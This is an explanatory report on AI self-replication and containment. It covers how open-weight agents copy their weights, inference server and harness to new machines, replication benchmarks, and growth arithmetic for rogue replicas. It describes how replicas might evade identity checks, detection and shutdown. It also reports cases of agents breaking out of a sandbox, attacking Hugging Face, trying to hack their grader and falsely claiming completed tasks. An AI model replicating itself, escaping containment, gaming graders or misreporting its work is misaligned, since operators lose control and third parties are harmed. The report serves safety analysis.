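# Whether an open-weight AI agent could copy itself across several countries, and what that means for containment

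## What an AI agent needs in order to copy itself

In May 2026 the research group Palisade Research reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) that an AI agent started on a machine in Canada had broken into prepared servers in the United States, Finland and India. It installed its own model on each server and started a working copy there. The agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone may download, and no person intervened after the first command.

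AI researchers use "self-replication" to mean that an agent creates a separate running copy of itself, a replica, which keeps working if someone switches the original off. AI companies and safety researchers have watched for this ability because it is relevant to loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. How serious it is in practice depends on what a copy consists of, what hardware it needs, and who could stop it.

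### The parts of a running agent

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which training produces and which determine how the model responds to text. The file can't run by itself. An ordinary program called an inference server has to load the weights into memory and use them to compute a response. Palisade's agents used vLLM, a free and widely used inference server.

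With its weights and an inference server, a model can answer questions. To act, it also needs a harness, the software that runs commands, operates tools and keeps notes. The harness sends the model a task (the prompt), and the model replies with, say, a command to list the files on a machine. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record of the session and sends the whole record back, and the model replies with the next command. An agent is a model working in this loop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to.

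A working replica therefore needs the weights, an inference server, the harness and a prompt, all on the new machine. Without the harness, the copy can only reply to messages, and without a prompt it has no task. An agent can appear to spread without copying its weights. If it installs its harness on ten more computers that all send their requests to the original inference server, ten more machines carry out commands, but only one model is running, and switching off that server stops them all. In the four-country test, each new machine held the full weights and ran them locally, so a replica depended on nothing outside itself once the transfer was complete.

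Air and colleagues counted a replication as successful when the model on the new machine answered requests. For a chain of copies, the replica also had to launch an agent against the next target. The software poses little difficulty, since the inference server and the harnesses used with the Qwen models are open source, but the weights are large.

### How much memory a copy takes

A graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI, works quickly only on numbers held in its own memory. The new host must therefore have enough of that memory for the entire set of weights. The size of the set is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the file) multiplied by the bytes that each one occupies. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, and in the common 16-bit format each takes 2 bytes:

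27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB.

Palisade ran this model on a single processor with 80 GB of memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, that leaves 26 GB for the model's working record of the text it is processing. Rounding the parameters more coarsely shrinks the file further but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A larger model in the same tests, with 122 billion parameters, took up about 119 GB, or roughly 1 byte per parameter, and ran on two such processors.

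The most capable models are much larger. Their developers seldom publish sizes, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some are thought to exceed 5 trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size of weights | 80 GB processors needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
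| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | about 1 | about 119 GB | 2 |
| Hypothetical frontier model | 5 trillion | 2 | 10,000 GB | 125 |

Even at 1 byte per parameter, the hypothetical model would fill the memory of 63 processors, which would need fast connections between them. As Nolan notes, models of this size have to run in data centers, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. A replica of Qwen3.6-27B needs only one processor, of a type that cloud companies rent out for $1 to $2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues.

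The need for suitable processors still limits how far an agent could spread. Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have them, and an agent would have to find one that also has a weakness it could exploit. They expect this limit to loosen as capable models get smaller, and they say Qwen3.6-27B can already run on a high-end consumer graphics card.

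### Stealing the weights and running a copy

Self-exfiltration and self-replication are different events, though discussions of runaway AI often merge them. Self-exfiltration is a model moving its own weights out of the place where its operator keeps them. Self-replication requires a running copy at the destination. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, separates the two. It divides autonomous replication into obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, replicating onto computing hardware, and persisting there for long periods.

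Exfiltration and self-replication can each happen without the other. A model that smuggled its weights to an outside server but never ran there would have exfiltrated itself without replicating. An agent built on a public model can replicate without smuggling anything. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out that the weights it had to install were available on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and downloaded them from there instead of copying them from its host. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, says that an AI worm (a worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine without human help) could likewise either carry its weights along or download them again from a public site.

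Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through a service. Stealing the weights is therefore the main barrier to replication. They sit on guarded machines, and the size of the file makes the theft slow. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, 10,000 GB takes about 22 hours to move, while 54 GB takes about seven minutes. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both closed models, had no way to transfer their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen's instead. When Opus succeeded, the new machine ran a copy of Qwen rather than of Opus. Air and colleagues point out that a closed model trying to spread might use a substitute like this, or train a smaller model to imitate itself. The smaller model would then spread, with whatever abilities it has.

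An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run without the developer's involvement. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. After release, the developer can no longer decide who has access, monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. Since the weights don't have to be stolen, the question is whether copies can run and spread without an operator, meaning a person or organization that knowingly runs them and can be held responsible for them.

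Researchers disagree about how much the missing barrier matters. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework's list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, co-wrote the framework. Removing one barrier does change little if the others hold, and open-weight models have been weaker than closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that they trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. But with a lag of that length, open-weight agents may well be able to do whatever closed agents can do today within about a year.

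### Being able to and being inclined to

Reports of self-copying AI tend to confuse capability, which is whether a system can copy itself when told to, with propensity, which is whether it does so without being told. Palisade measured capability, using a prompt that instructed the agent to break into the target and install a copy of the model there. A high success rate in such a test is no evidence that the agent would have tried this unprompted, and an agent strongly inclined to spread would be harmless in this respect if it failed at every attempt.

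Much of the criticism of replication research depends on this distinction. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who objected when Anthropic published its study in October 2026 that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread. The objection is sound as a point about propensity, but it matters much less if the worry is a person who gives the same instruction on purpose. Criminals and state hacking groups have been writing worms for decades.

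Air and colleagues describe two threats. People could deliberately release an AI worm, or an agent could start to copy itself on its own initiative. The difference matters for prevention because a human sender can be deterred or arrested, but the police have nobody to look for if an agent acts alone. Prevention then has to come from how developers train and confine the agent. The difference matters less once the replicas are running. A sender who built in no way to recall the worm has little more control over it than anyone else, and the people cleaning up have the same machines to deal with in either case.

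### Breaking in, breaking out, and escape

By autumn 2026, newspapers were using "rogue AI" for events that had little in common. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), a guide for general readers by one of the researchers behind RepliBench, describes four types of rogue AI activity: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut counts only the first two as having happened, and calls the others hypothetical but perhaps near.

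Breaking in is unauthorized access to somebody's computer, by technical means or trickery. Sourbut treats it as an old problem to which AI agents now contribute. He estimates that criminals, viruses and phishing already do trillions of dollars of damage a year, but he considers the problem largely manageable because defenders find and fix weaknesses about as fast as attackers find them. Breaking out is when an agent gets past the limits of the environment its operator put it in. In a 2026 case that involved both, an OpenAI model under test hacked its way out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and then attacked Hugging Face, apparently in search of the answers to its test, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part.

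An agent can break in or break out without moving its weights. It can send commands to a distant computer while its model keeps running in the developer's data center, and the developer can stop the agent by switching the model off there. Full escape is the type that bears on self-replication, because an agent that has left its operator's machines for good must have its weights, server and harness running on someone else's. Insider infiltration involves an AI system that already has a trusted place inside an organization, and it doesn't require copying.

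Palisade's test does not change Sourbut's count. The agent broke into servers and copied itself, but the researchers had set up every machine it reached, and they ended the experiment after the third copy.

### What containment relies on

Containing a model means being able to find every running copy, stop it, and keep anyone or anything from starting it again. With a closed model, this depends on the company that runs the service. It knows which data centers hold the weights and can stop the model in all of them. Governments also know which company to address, and an order to cut off access makes sense only because one company controls that access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes such an order from 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier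 models.

The arrangement still depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems in July 2026, and according to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI seems to have realized only several days later that its own model was responsible. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the AI laboratories tightened their test environments after that summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind.

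Replicas of an open-weight model would offer none of the three supports. The owner of a hijacked server may not know that a model is running on it. The machines could be anywhere that has a suitable processor, and each would have to be shut off separately, by a different owner and perhaps under a different country's law. Finding the weights on a machine would not be enough, because thousands of people run the same file for ordinary purposes. An investigator would also have to show what the copy was doing and on whose behalf. The developer can take down the download page, but that would not keep a stopped copy from starting again, because the file remains on every computer that has already downloaded it.

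## Arguments about whether copies could survive without an operator

An unattended replica will eventually lose its machine. Owners reinstall their servers, cloud companies close unpaid accounts, and security teams delete what they find. A population of replicas lasts only if it gains machines at least as fast as it loses them, which takes more than the ability to copy files. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called this wider ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers acquiring resources, making copies and coping with unfamiliar problems. Their team later became METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own.

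Nobody has reported a population of copies surviving without an operator outside a laboratory, so the debate rests on arguments about money and hardware, simple calculations of growth, and forecasts.

### Income, hardware, evasion and growth

METR set out the case in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. The rogue agents it describes would earn money, use it to get computing power, evade attempts to shut them down, and run more copies with whatever was left over.

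METR's example of how agents could earn money is business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. METR estimates that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of this market. The market is therefore large enough to matter, but the estimate doesn't show that agents could win such a share. They would have to compete with human criminals, who already work in this market and can use the same models as tools.

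METR treats computing power of more than 10,000 "H100 equivalents" as a dangerous scale. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center processor, and the version Palisade used has 80 GB of memory. Going by memory alone, 10,000 of them could hold 10,000 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, but only 80 copies of a model with 5 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so 10,000 would cost about $220 million to $350 million a year. Agents with 5% of the email-fraud market, METR's other figure, could roughly afford that if they could find companies willing to rent to them.

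An agent trying to rent servers would have difficulty evading identity checks because it has no passport or registered business. It would have to use a stolen identity, invent a customer or pay a person to front for it. Once past the check, it would look like any other paying customer, and the provider would have little reason to inspect what it was running. An agent that hijacked machines would avoid both the identity check and the rent, but the owner of each machine would have a reason to remove it.

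A population of copies on rented processors grows if each copy earns more than it costs to run. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B on a processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour has to earn $24 to $48 a day to break even. If it earns twice its rent, it can pay for a second copy, which can do the same. But the copies compete for the same victims, so the population stops growing when one more copy would not earn enough to cover its rent.

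METR's researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents would ever reach the dangerous scale. A capability threshold is a useful warning only if crossing it fairly reliably leads to serious harm, so METR gave the threshold for autonomous replication lower priority. AI companies have also given it lower priority. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first required stronger safeguards for any model capable of autonomous replication. The 2024 version made the ability a "checkpoint" that no longer required them, and the 2026 version dropped it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so a model's results on it no longer hold up a release.

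### When spread dies out

Whether replicas rent or steal their machines, the same arithmetic decides whether their number grows. Suppose a replica produces a working successor every T hours on average, and somebody removes the replica after L hours on average. Over its lifetime it produces about

R = L / T

successors. R is the reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics. If R is above one, each replica more than replaces itself and the population grows. If R stays below one, the population shrinks and dies out. The speed of growth depends on the same two quantities, because each replica adds 1/T new ones per hour on average while defenders remove 1/L. The hourly growth rate is therefore 1/T − 1/L, which is positive only when L is longer than T.

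T is the total time between one success and the next, including failed attempts and the search for a machine that has both a weakness and enough memory. The search takes longer as suitable machines run out. If an agent checks machines at a steady pace and the number of suitable ones falls to a fifth, finding one will take about five times as long.

An example with invented numbers shows how defenders can use either quantity. Suppose 10,000 exposed machines could hold a copy, each copy takes 24 hours to make another, and defenders take 96 hours to remove a copy.

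| Case (all numbers invented) | Suitable machines | T, hours per successor | L, hours until removal | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 24 | 96 | 4 |
| Faster removal | 10,000 | 24 | 18 | 0.75 |
| Fewer exposed machines | 2,000 | 120 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Some of both | 4,000 | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |

Under the starting assumptions, each replica makes four more before it is removed. Defenders can stop the spread by removing replicas within 18 hours or by securing 8,000 of the 10,000 machines. They can also stop it by halving the removal time and securing 6,000 machines, which may be easier than relying on either measure alone.

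Whether owners fix the weakness that let a replica in matters as much as how quickly they delete the replica. In the starting case, R falls to one when replicas occupy three quarters of the suitable machines, because a search then takes four times as long. If owners delete the replica but leave the weakness, the machine can be infected again, and the population can stay near that level indefinitely. If they also fix the weakness, each cleanup leaves fewer suitable machines, so the population peaks and then falls.

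Getting R below one would not stop the spread immediately. With R at 0.8, 100 replicas would produce 80 successors, which would produce 64, and so on, for about 400 more in total before the spread died out. New launches would also keep the number up. If people launched ten new replicas a day in the case with 2,000 machines, the population would settle at around 200, even with R below one. This is a particular problem with open-weight models, because anyone who has the file can launch another replica.

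The mean lifetime of a replica can also differ greatly from the median. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders remove nine replicas in ten after 10 hours, but the tenth sits on a neglected server for 1,000 hours. The median lifetime is 10 hours, but the formula uses the mean, which is 109 hours. With T at 24 hours, using the median would wrongly imply that the spread is dying out, when the reproduction number is about 4.5. A small group of neglected machines can therefore sustain the population even if well-run companies remove replicas from their own machines within a day.

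Air and colleagues use real figures to compare replication time with detection time. A replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. Dividing the detection time by the replication time gives a reproduction number between 240 and 480. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of the runs it did not refuse, which lowers the range to between 80 and 160 if failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

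These numbers are far too high for the open internet. The researchers gave the agent its target, so the search took almost no time, and the target had one weakness and no defenses. Air and colleagues say that finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it, and nobody has measured how long it would take. If replicas survived for ten days on average but each needed more than ten days to find and take over another machine, they would eventually die out.

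### Palisade's simulator

Palisade also built a public simulator of growth without that bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it simulates successive rounds of copying, using the replication times and success rates from the tests and assuming an unlimited supply of targets. With the results for Claude Opus 4.6, it projected 13,000 replicas in twelve hours.

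At this pace, the population would double about every 53 minutes and reach 169 million after a day, so the assumption of unlimited targets can't hold for long. Palisade calls the result an upper limit and says hardened defenses would stop most real attempts immediately.

The figure is even more hypothetical because it is based on Opus's success rate. Opus's successful runs left behind copies of a Qwen model, which was much less successful at replicating, so a real chain would not have maintained that rate. The simulation is better read as an illustration of what an open-weight model as capable as Opus might do against an unlimited number of weak targets.

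If defenders need days to notice an intrusion, nearly all the simulated copies would still be running after twelve hours. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether a population could last. That depends on what happens after the easy targets are gone and the owners have started to respond.

### How many machines could hold a copy

No published count covers all the machines that an agent could reach, break into and run on. The closest is *Silent Brothers*, a survey of computers that already run open-weight models and are visible from the internet. SentinelLABS, a security research group, conducted it with Censys, a company that maps the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries with exposed copies of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware.

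Far fewer hosts are available at any one moment. Thirty-six percent of the hosts appeared only once in the period, and a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. SentinelLABS describes about 5,000 as both highly capable and highly available, with an average uptime of 87%.

Many of these machines may also have too little memory. The most common models on them had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most were in formats that use about half a byte per parameter, so a 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 7 GB. Qwen3.6-27B needs 13.5 GB at the same compression and 54 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, not counting its working record. Some owners surely have memory to spare, but running a 7 GB model doesn't show that a machine can fit a 54 GB one.

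The survey also does not cover processors that run other software, or those inside company networks that an intruder could reach from a less protected computer. Some of the machines it counts may not be open to takeover, because a stranger may be able to send questions to an exposed model without being able to install anything on the machine. The number of possible hosts could therefore be higher or lower than the survey's total, but the total gives a sense of scale. At the pace of Palisade's simulator, replicas would use up the persistent core in less than 13 hours and all 175,108 hosts in a little over 15.

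The core would also fall well short of METR's dangerous scale if most of it is modest hardware. If each of the 23,000 machines had a tenth of an H100's computing power (an invented figure), together they would equal 2,300 H100s. To reach 10,000, a population would need to rent capacity, break into data centers or get useful work out of much weaker devices. Zhou and Freeman consider that last possibility and expect that a replicator on household devices might take days to double. It would still grow, though slowly, if the owners of those devices never checked them.

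### Owners who notice and defenders with better models

A replica is easier to notice than most malware. It has to bring in or download tens of gigabytes, and it occupies an expensive processor that the owner probably bought for other work. If that work slows down or fails, the owner has a reason to investigate, even without any security software. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual processor use, new inference servers and network scanning among the signs that could reveal a replica.

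They also explain why these signs may not be enough. Companies that work with AI move large models and start inference servers every day. In the tests, the agents varied how they transferred the weights and set up each copy, so defenders could not rely on one pattern. An owner whose processor sits idle most of the time might notice nothing. A replica may last for hours on a busy server and for months on a forgotten one, so replicas on forgotten servers raise the average lifetime and produce most of the successors.

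Defenders have an advantage because companies and governments can run the best closed models, which are some months ahead of open-weight ones. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Mythos was already finding thousands of serious, previously unknown software weaknesses. If defenders find and fix these before an open-weight model can exploit them, that model will have fewer suitable machines to copy itself to. Defenders can also use agents to look for replicas, which would shorten L.

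Better models give defenders a real but uneven advantage. Finding a weakness does not fix it on a server whose owner never installs updates. The gap in ability between frontier and open-weight models may also be narrower in hacking than in other tasks. Air and colleagues cite work by the security company AISLE in which small open-weight models with a well-built harness matched frontier models on some offensive tasks. Defenders also have to close every weakness on a machine, because an attacker needs only one. Better models should therefore reduce the number of exposed machines considerably, but not to zero. R can fall below one well before every machine is secure.

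### Could anyone shut down agents of roughly human ability?

The sharpest disagreement is about agents roughly as capable as a skilled human criminal, because a much less capable agent would struggle to find new hosts and a much more capable one might defeat any defense.

In Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, warns that "we're rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, since it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. His warning deserves to be taken seriously because the police can't arrest a replica, and losing one copy does little harm to the others. Replicas can also work around the clock, and unlike an ordinary worm, an agent can study an unfamiliar defense and try something else.

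The number of machines alone does not settle whether copies could survive, however, as ordinary worms have infected far more than a few thousand. The argument that the copies could be shut down starts with their dependence on processors that someone else owns or controls. A human criminal can lie low for a year with a laptop and some savings, but a replica can do nothing unless a suitable processor is running it. Agents of human ability would also face human experts with better models, far more hardware and the cooperation of most cloud companies. Human criminals of equal skill already face such opponents, and they have not taken over the internet, although the police have never eliminated them.

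The disagreement is partly about what counts as successful containment. Removing every copy of an open-weight agent may well be impossible, because a copy could survive on one forgotten machine and anyone can start another. It is much easier to keep the number of copies small, which requires only that R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, stay below one. A small and shrinking population would do limited damage, even if it could never be fully eliminated.

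People could help the agents survive. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals who use AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about AI acting out of control on its own. A criminal group can supply machines, pay bills and restart whatever defenders remove. This help raises R, so a population with human backers should be able to survive in conditions where an abandoned one would die out.

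### A scenario with a million rogue agents

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* presents a scenario in which shutdown fails. An independent author wrote it as a variation on AI 2027, a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project. In this scenario, the first wave of rogue agents appears in mid-2026, after a developer openly releases a sufficiently capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, while others deliberately release it with starting money and orders to copy itself. The number of rogue agents reaches about 100,000 by November 2026, about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

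In November, 70% of the agents try to earn money, 20% take part in cyberwarfare, 7% have various other goals and 3% set out to do harm. Governments form teams to hunt the agents, but by then there are so many that removing them all would require shutting down most data centers, which would cost too much. The authorities go after the most harmful agents first. Later they require cloud companies to check their customers thoroughly, but the agents get around the checks with stolen identities, hacking and paid helpers. Some providers resist the rules because they profit from having the agents as customers.

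Replicas multiply much more slowly in the scenario than in the simulator. Even starting from a single replica at the beginning of July, they would need to double only every eight or nine days to reach 100,000 in November, and by early 2027 the doubling time is six or seven weeks. If replicas lasted ten days on average, a doubling every nine days would mean that each produced about 1.8 successors, one every 5.6 days. Cutting the average lifetime below 5.6 days would then have made their number fall. Governments in the story lose because they react only after months, when there are already many replicas, not because the agents spread too fast for any response.

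It is harder to explain how the agents would pay for their processors. If each of the 100,000 agents rented its own at $1 to $2 an hour, the total would be $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion a year, several times the income METR expected from 5% of the email-fraud market. Agents can share a processor, which would reduce the bill, and some would steal computing capacity or use government funds. Without these savings, a population of this size would need several large sources of income within months of first appearing.

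The scenario's date of November 2026 has passed, and Sourbut's guide from the same year still lists full escape as hypothetical. Hidden replicas could exist, but 100,000 agents committing fraud and attacking infrastructure would be hard to miss. The missed date is also some evidence against the scenario's mechanism, because open-weight models that could copy themselves onto weakly defended servers were available by May 2026 and no widespread copying was seen afterward. Either moving from easy test targets to the real internet is harder than the scenario assumes, or few people have seriously tried.

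### Amodei's warning about a swarm

The most prominent recent forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds closed models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei (2026) worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That period runs from about March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

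Amodei bases his argument on the attack on Hugging Face that summer. He says OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have caused a catastrophe, and that AI is improving fast enough to produce such a swarm soon. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

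The incident is better evidence about what agents may be inclined to do than about whether they could survive, because the swarm ran on its developer's computers, where the developer could have switched it off. Such a swarm could leave behind a botnet of ordinary malware, which fits on almost any device and could keep running after the agents were gone. Defenders would then face a familiar problem on a very large scale, but without a model adapting to their responses.

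The botnet could keep adapting only if a model kept running somewhere. The swarm could steal its own weights, but a frontier model needs dozens of connected processors, and few places have them. It could instead install a smaller open-weight model on any suitable machines it had captured. Those replicas would need no further help from the original swarm, but they would be less capable than the agents that installed them. They would, however, start with many machines already under their control, an advantage that neither METR's email fraudsters nor Palisade's agent had. Even if their R were below one, hundreds of thousands of replicas could do a lot of damage before they died out.

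## Tests of single skills, and of copying when access is given

Researchers have been measuring the abilities behind these forecasts since 2023. Some studies tested the skills replication requires one at a time, while others gave an agent access to the machine it needed and asked it only to copy itself. According to Air and colleagues, no study before Palisade's combined breaking into a machine with copying in a single run. Newer models have surpassed most of the earlier results, but the studies still show which steps became easy first and which stayed hard.

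### Twelve tasks in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues gave twelve tasks to four agents, three running on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to obtaining a student's university login with a fake email. The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the emails. Each agent tried each task once. When an agent refused on ethical grounds, the researchers rewrote the refusal and let the agent continue, because they were measuring ability rather than willingness.

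Nine of the 48 attempts succeeded, all on the four easiest of the 12 tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the most-read BBC articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. The best agent completed all four.

Three of those eight tasks resembled parts of self-replication. The first was to install GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on a rented server. One of the four agents set up a server and downloaded some relevant code, which the researchers counted as a partial success, and the other three got less far. The second task was to write a new agent. The third was to make sure that the agent's own harness would restart after a shutdown. The Claude agent issued a command that would have killed the harness if the harness had been running on that machine.

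The agents often made plausible plans but could not recover when a step went wrong. In the fake-email task, one GPT-4 agent researched a different person with the same name as the student and built an unconvincing login page. It then got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately chose tasks easier than real replication. An agent able to survive on its own should pass nearly all of them, so failing most of them was good evidence that these agents could not do so. Passing them all would have been much weaker evidence that they could. The researchers also left weight theft out of their definition of the ability so that the definition would still apply to a model whose weights had leaked, and it therefore fits open-weight models well.

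They warned that better harnesses or further training could soon produce more capable agents. By December 2024, agents running on open-weight models were installing and starting models more than ten times the size of GPT-J.

### RepliBench

Black and colleagues published RepliBench in April 2025. They worked out what a model would need to replicate on its own, then broke each requirement down into skills they could test. This produced 86 tasks in 20 families across four domains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the tests in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. AISI's *RepliBench* post describes tasks from each domain and how the models performed.

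| Domain | Example task | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, or pass an identity check with a made-up ID | Good at using cloud companies' websites, but failed the identity check completely |
| Obtaining weights | Move weights to another server past security of varying strength | Succeeded against simple security, but struggled with more realistic defenses |
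| Replicating onto hardware | Start copies across a network and see whether each can do the same | Struggled |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled |

The failed identity checks suggest that renting servers was still a real obstacle for agents in early 2025. Several models tried to draw an ID card from simple shapes. AISI expected later models to do much better, because image generation had improved since the tests.

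The best of the five models that Black and colleagues report on was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored above 50% on a measure called pass@10 in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10.

A model that fails 93% of its tries still has a pass@10 of about 52%, because the chance that all ten tries fail is 0.93^10, or about 48%.

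The measure suits steps that an agent can easily retry, such as starting an inference server that keeps crashing. It overstates an agent's ability on steps where failure has consequences. A cloud company may block an account after a failed identity check, and a clumsy attempt to steal weights may alert the people guarding them.

Some of the scores may also have been too low. AISI saw some models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, and others refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. These runs count as failures even if the model had the necessary skill. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving rapidly.

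### From under 5% to over 60%

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, uses 11 of the benchmark's 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. These are success rates on a smaller set of tests, so they can't be compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 families out of 20.

The improvement was uneven. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, the early stages of replication, but still had trouble installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), found significant obstacles to persistent replication in both open-weight and closed models, including difficulty retaining information over a long task and making decisions across several agents.

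AISI considered it unlikely that any of the models it tested could replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not show that a model could do this, or that it would try without instructions.

AISI's blog listed no newer RepliBench scores as of late October 2026, but the 2025 figures are almost certainly out of date. In mid-2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If open-weight models lag by a similar amount in replication skills, they reached the 60% level by about early 2026.

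### Copying with the access supplied

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the copying process from start to finish, but supplied the computer. They used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Each agent could run commands on a computer with eight data-center processors, enough to run two full copies of the model at once. It started in a folder containing its own weights and the code of its harness. The researchers told it to replicate itself on that computer and then left it alone.

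A trial counted as successful if a second agent was running at the end, separate from the first and with the same abilities. The copy needed its own inference server and harness. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. Neither model ever refused. In three trials, Llama did not work out how to replicate. One mistake was failing to realize that a copy needs its own running model. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own inference server, which ended its run.

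With only ten trials, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate run from about 19% to 81% for Llama and from about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen. The study therefore doesn't establish that Qwen was better, but it does show that both models could do the task fairly often.

The copy was a separate program, but it ran on the same computer as the original, so switching off that computer would have stopped both. The group had first copied agents between two networked machines, using compressed weights, but moved to one isolated machine for safety. The published success rates come from that machine.

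*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025) extended the work to 32 models and made the task harder. The agent had to copy itself into a second container, a walled-off environment that behaves much like a separate computer. Given login details for the service that allocated the container, it had to log in, transfer its weights and harness, install any missing software, and start the model and harness. The researchers had purposely left some required software off the list that came with the harness.

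A trial succeeded if the inference server and the harness were both running in the new container and the replica answered a greeting. The larger models had two hours and the smaller ones had 40 minutes. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, and the much smaller Qwen2.5 32B had the highest success rate, 70%. Qwen2.5 14B succeeded in 30% of its trials. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 30 GB, little more than half the space needed for the model in Palisade's four-country test.

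Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability, tended to replicate more often, and none scoring below about 39 succeeded. The count of eleven may be slightly low, because a model with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials. But one success in ten trials is an easy standard, much like pass@10.

Both containers were on the same physical server, so shutting it down could have stopped both the original and the copy. Palisade's test in May 2026 went beyond both Fudan studies because the agent had to break into the target, and the replica ran on a machine in another country.

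### How much copying alone shows

Any system administrator can copy a folder and start two programs, and a short script can do the same. Pan and colleagues' instructions for a human have only five steps. An agent that already controls a suitable machine has got past the main obstacles. Seen this way, the Fudan agents completed a routine installation, and the 2024 paper's claim that they had crossed a "red line" overstates the danger.

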